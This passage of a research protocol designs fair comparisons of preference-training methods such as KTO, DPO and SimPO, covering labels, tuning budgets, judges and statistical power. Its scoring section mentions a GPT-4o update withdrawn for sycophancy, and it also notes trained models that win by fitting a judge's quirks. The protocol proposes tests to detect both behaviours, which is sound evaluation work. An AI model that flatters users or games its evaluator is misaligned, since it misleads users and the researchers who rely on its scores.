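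| Separated topics | 20,000 | 1 | good if rated 3 or 4 | good and bad labels mostly on different topics |

Moving from true pairs to broken-up pairs also changes the loss, but every later step can use the same loss. The true pairs and broken-up pairs both exclude prompts whose responses tied, so researchers should train on the thresholded ratings twice, once without those prompts and once with them. Comparing the thresholded ratings with the full-budget singles then shows whether 20,000 labels help more when used for second responses or for new prompts.

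The separated topics can follow the earlier example of writing and code, with 8,000 good and 2,000 bad answers for writing, and 2,000 good and 8,000 bad for code. The full-budget singles should use the same topics with 5,000 good and 5,000 bad answers for each, so that the two sets differ only in how the labels are distributed across topics. If half the responses on each topic are good, 16,000 prompts per topic will supply enough of each label.

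To check whether a model has learned which answers are better or only which topics get lower ratings, researchers set aside 1,000 prompts with two rated responses each and count how often the implicit reward ranks the two correctly. A model that relied on topic alone would score close to 50%. Researchers should set aside validation and test prompts before building any training set, because splitting the data by record could put one response to a prompt in the training set and the other in the test set.

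File order also matters, because Hugging Face's trainer reads the file in order when it builds the mismatched examples for KTO's reference point. If the two halves of each broken-up pair are next to each other, half of the supposedly mismatched responses will match their prompts. Researchers therefore need to shuffle the file first.

#### Thresholds and noise

Nobody knows how good a response must be for real users to label it good, so the test should also run with cutoffs of 2 and 4. Changing the cutoff changes the share of good labels, and KTO's two weights should change with that share. A method that wins at only one cutoff is a risky choice for a log of real user feedback.

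Researchers should add errors to the ratings before deriving any labels from them, so that every format contains the same mistakes. If they instead flip 20% of the single labels at random and reverse 20% of the true pairs, 4% of the broken-up pairs would have both labels reversed and 32% would have two identical labels. KTO and DPO would then be trained on different kinds of error.

Random noise is the easier case for KTO, so a second version should contain a systematic error, such as an extra point for any response that agrees with the user.

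### Baselines and what each one gets

| Baseline | Training signal | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on good responses | good labels only | ignores the bad responses |
| KTO | binary labels | – |
| BCO, with and without prompt matching | binary labels | matching needs a text-embedding model |
| DPO on converted pairs | each rated response against a new one, ordered by the label | gets new responses |
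| Reward-model route | DPO on new pairs ordered by a classifier of the single labels | gets new responses and a second model |
| DPO on true pairs | order of the two ratings | gets a second rated response to each prompt |

SFT comes first because it often does surprisingly well, and a method that doesn't beat it has gained nothing from the bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO with good examples only. Its average over six benchmarks was 31.1 with $\beta=0.1$ and 29.6 with $\beta=0.01$, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same data.

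DPO trained on true pairs serves as a reference for measuring how much performance is lost when the second response is missing. It isn't one of the candidate methods, because a developer with an unpaired log can't use it. The test should also include SimPO trained on the same pairs, since it did well in earlier comparisons.

The two routes that generate responses have an advantage over KTO and BCO, because new responses are useful whatever the loss. Researchers can measure this advantage by giving KTO the same new responses, labelled good or bad by the same classifier. If KTO then improves as much as DPO, the improvement comes from the new responses.

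Methods that use ratings, such as DRO, need a second run on binary labels. Researchers can also bring KTO closer to a rating method by giving more weight to extreme scores, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest. A response rated 0 or 4 would then count for more than one rated 2 or 3.

### Tuning

Hyperparameter settings can affect results more than the choice of method. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They measured quality in Elo points, as in chess ratings. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, so it should win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over SFT was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below SFT. Tuning one method carefully but not the other can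 therefore easily reverse their ranking.

Using the same settings for every method doesn't make a comparison fair. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, which they attribute to KTO's implicit rewards tending to be much smaller. They recommend starting at 5e-6, whereas DPO's default for an 8-billion-parameter model is 5e-7. But Hugging Face now advises that at $\beta=0.1$ KTO's rate should typically not exceed 1e-6, and that smaller values of $\beta$ need smaller rates. A search for KTO should cover both recommendations, for example from 5e-7 to 1e-5.

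#### A ranking that reverses with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with a learning rate of 1e-6 for every method and $\beta=0.1$ for every preference method. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
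| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the four methods reverses completely, which Li attributes to model size. The larger model was trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

The settings may also have contributed. Meng and colleagues ran SimPO with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so a pair reaches the target margin only when the average log-probabilities of its two responses differ by 5. The typical token in the preferred response is then about 150 times as probable as in the other. With $\beta=2.5$ and the same $\gamma$, a difference of 0.2 would be enough, which makes the typical token about 22% more probable. Li's SimPO therefore kept pushing pairs apart long after it had separated them. Li also ran KTO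 at a fifth of the learning rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

SFT had a different advantage, since it learned from the dataset's own solutions while the preference methods learned from pairs the model wrote. SimPO's lead over DPO on the larger model is also small, about 1.4 standard errors on 1,319 problems. But SimPO's rise from last place is far too large to be chance, so a researcher can't assume that unsuitable settings always hurt a method by the same amount.

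SimPO came much closer to DPO when it had its own hyperparameter search. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search over four learning rates and values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10 for an 8-billion-parameter model. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4, although SimPO trailed by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. The model and data differ from Li's, so tuning may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

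#### Equal search budgets

An equal budget should mean the same number of training runs for each method, not the same number of values for each setting, because some methods have more settings. Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO's loss has one setting and KTO's has three ($\beta$ and two weights). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly objects to comparisons with KTO and SimPO, whose extra settings give them more room for tuning.

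*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a sensible two-stage search. The researchers first varied the settings of each loss at a fixed learning rate, then tried four learning rates with the best two combinations. Even this search takes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, because SimPO also has a margin to tune.

Trying twenty random combinations of settings for each method would be simpler and would give every method the same number of trials. With twenty combinations, there is an 88% chance that at least one falls in the best tenth of the search range, compared with 41% for five. The search over KTO's weights can be limited to two options, giving the good examples either the same total weight as the bad ones or a third more. When the numbers of good and bad examples were unequal, Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best results with equal total weight on UltraFeedback and with a third more on their other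 data.

Some published comparisons are far larger. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Li, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, about 200 per algorithm, at a single model size.

Short runs can reduce the compute needed. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings after about 30% of training and again at the end. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Researchers could train all twenty combinations for 30% of the full length and finish only the best five, which would take as much compute as 9.5 full runs. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so a pilot should check that early rankings predict final rankings as well for KTO and BCO as for DPO.

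Settings tuned on one dataset or model size can perform badly on another. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback at 8 and 14 billion parameters. Settings that did well on their two smallest models also tended to do badly on the three larger ones. Researchers therefore need to repeat the search for each training set and model size. If they don't have the resources for this, it is better to test fewer cutoffs and noise levels than to tune less.

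#### Choosing the winner of each search

Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing settings. In the experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the setting with the lowest validation loss was on average halfway between the best and worst in overall quality, and on the smallest model it had the worst chat quality. DPO and KTO losses are also on different scales.

A win rate on 500 validation prompts is a better way to choose each method's settings, provided the researchers fix the criterion in advance and use it for every method. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4e-7 for chat quality and 2e-6 for tests with known answers, so tuning one method for chat and another for mathematics would bias both comparisons.

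The winning model then needs a new score on test prompts. A win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If twenty settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring one would on average look 4.2 points better than it was. With five settings, the overestimate would be 2.6 points, so a method can appear to lead only because more of its settings were tried. Picking the best of several saved checkpoints also inflates the score, so every method should get the same number of them.

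#### The starting model

Every method should start from the same SFT model, which also serves as the reference model if the loss needs one. SFT on the good responses seems to reduce KTO's advantage over DPO, so the test should run every method from both a general instruction-tuned model and the same model after SFT on the good responses in the training set.

The good responses used to train the starting model must come from the set under test. If the single-response runs start from a model trained to imitate every preferred response in the true pairs, that model has already learned from responses that should have been withheld.

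### Scoring

The judge that rated the training data shouldn't score the results, because a method could win by fitting that judge's quirks. It's better to use two judges from different developers than to use one. Mahadik and colleagues used a Qwen model and a Gemma model, whose rankings of DPO settings correlated at 0.90 or more for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its responses were too similar to tell apart. Even when two judges agree closely, they may share a bias.

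#### Comparisons and ratings disagree

The form of the judgement also affects the result. Bansal, Dang and Grover asked people and GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate responses one at a time and to compare the same responses in pairs. The ratings and comparisons agreed on only about 41% of pairs for people and 42% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Most of the disagreement involved a tie in one format but not the other. When both formats showed a clear preference, the preferences conflicted 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ordinary inconsistency explains part of this. In a separate check of comparisons, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. Some of the disagreement also came from people judging responses by different criteria. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one,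 while those who rated it separately marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. People compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over Alpaca-7B's ordinary responses.

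| Reward model's training data | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons looks much better when people judge by comparison, but no better when they judge by rating. With 553 prompts, the 5.9-point lead in the first column is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point gap in the second is too small to distinguish from noise. This is fairly good evidence that judging by comparison favours models trained on comparisons, but it doesn't show that judging by rating favours models trained on ratings. The comparisons also cost four times as much as the ratings.

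AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score models by comparing responses, so they may favour DPO trained on direct comparisons over KTO trained on ratings. The true pairs in this protocol come from ratings, which avoids that problem. Researchers should still score every model with both comparisons and ratings of single responses, and should add a run of DPO on direct comparisons of the same total cost. They should show the judge each pair in both orders and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie.

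#### Length

Judges often prefer longer answers, and DPO, KTO and BCO produce answers of different lengths. To correct for this, researchers can fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=a+b\,\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{s}.$$

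The estimated win rate at equal lengths is $\sigma(a)$. Correcting for length can go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain something useful. The raw win rate and average length should therefore be reported alongside the corrected rate.

#### Accuracy and sycophancy

Tests with known answers can catch damage that a judge misses, as with the version of KTO whose BBH score collapsed while its win rate rose. But scores on these tests can reflect formatting rather than ability. Before any training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model answered 62.9% of GSM8K problems correctly when the scorer accepted answers in any format, and 10.7% when it required the expected one. A method could gain 50 points on the strict score just by teaching the model the format, so each task needs both a strict and a lenient score.

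A fair test also needs more than one task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of Li's methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, the task used for training, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, which has harder problems.

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic, which is reason enough to test for sycophancy. Researchers can take 1,000 factual questions that the starting model answers correctly and ask them again, with the user claiming to believe a wrong answer. The score is the share of answers that change. If 10% change, the standard error is about one percentage point. Researchers can also ask for feedback on the same essay twice, presenting it once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. These checks matter most for the training set with the extra point for agreement, because an honest judge's labels do little to reward flattery.

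### How many prompts and seeds

A win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this is 1.76 points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. If two methods are each measured against the same baseline and their errors are independent, the interval for the difference in their win rates extends 4.9 points either way, so a 3-point lead on AlpacaEval is weak evidence that one method is better.

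To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{d^2}$$

prompts, where $V$ is the variance of the result on one prompt. For two independent win rates near 50%, $V$ is 0.5. Using the same prompts for both methods lowers it, because both tend to win on the same prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Comparing the two methods directly with each other also gives 0.25. Near 50%, a 3-point difference against a common baseline corresponds to a direct win rate of about 53%.

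| Design | Smallest difference 805 prompts can reliably detect | Prompts needed for 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods against a baseline, independent errors | 7.0 points | 4,360 |
| Both methods against a baseline, correlation of 0.5 | 4.9 points | 2,180 |
| Direct comparison | 4.9 points | 2,180 |

A direct comparison on about 2,200 prompts is a reasonable plan for the main result. If the researchers test all 15 possible pairs of six methods and divide the significance level by 15 to correct for multiple comparisons, they need nearly 4,000 prompts. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory needs fewer prompts.

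Showing that two methods are equally good takes a different test, because a difference that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small. Two methods can be called within 3 points of each other only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3. If the methods are equal, a direct comparison needs about 2,380 prompts for an 80% chance of meeting this condition.

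These figures account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data, also changes the score. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li found a standard deviation between seeds of 0.6 points for DPO and about 1.8 for KTO and SimPO. If the standard deviation is 2 points for both methods being compared, detecting a 3-point difference takes at least seven seeds per method, even with unlimited test prompts. If it is 1 point, using five seeds per method leaves about two thirds of the allowable variance for the choice of prompts.

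Li also compared 20 losses, including KTO, with five seeds each, and found none significantly better than DPO after correcting for multiple tests. The experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but DPO's scores in this experiment had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five seeds per method, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 4.5 points, and the correction raises that minimum. ORPO, for example, scored 4.1 points above DPO and still missed the corrected significance threshold.

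Researchers should also check that changing the seed affects the training run. In Li's first runs, a bug in passing the seed kept the data in the same order every time, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. After Li fixed the bug, DPO averaged 49.08%. Hugging Face's KTO trainer could cause a similar problem because it reads the data file in order, so researchers should reshuffle the file for every seed.

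### What each outcome would license

In this table, "matches" means the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero, and "beats" means a significant lead in the comparison the researchers named in advance.

| Outcome | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| KTO or BCO matches DPO when trained on broken-up pairs | The loss doesn't need to know which responses belong together. This says nothing about prompts with one response. |
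| A method does as well on full-budget singles as on thresholded ratings | With 20,000 labels, new prompts are worth as much to this method as second responses. |
| A method gets worse on half-budget singles but recovers on full-budget singles | It needs the number of labels, not two responses to the same prompt. |
| A method does well on full-budget singles but badly on separated topics | It learns from single responses only when the prompt doesn't give the label away. Developers shouldn't use it on a real log without a correction. |
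| No method beats SFT on the good responses | The bad labels added nothing measurable in this setting. |
| DPO on converted pairs matches KTO, which has the same new responses | Pairwise training can work on unpaired feedback if the developer generates the missing responses. |
| DPO on true pairs beats every other method | Second responses are worth collecting at this budget, unless the developer has many more single labels than pairs. |
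| The winner changes with the judge, or between comparisons and ratings | Each result holds for one way of judging. Neither method is better overall. |
| A method wins more comparisons but loses accuracy or becomes more sycophantic | The judge prefers its answers. The model hasn't clearly improved. |
| The interval includes both zero and a difference of more than 3 points | The test was too small to rank the methods or to call them equal. |
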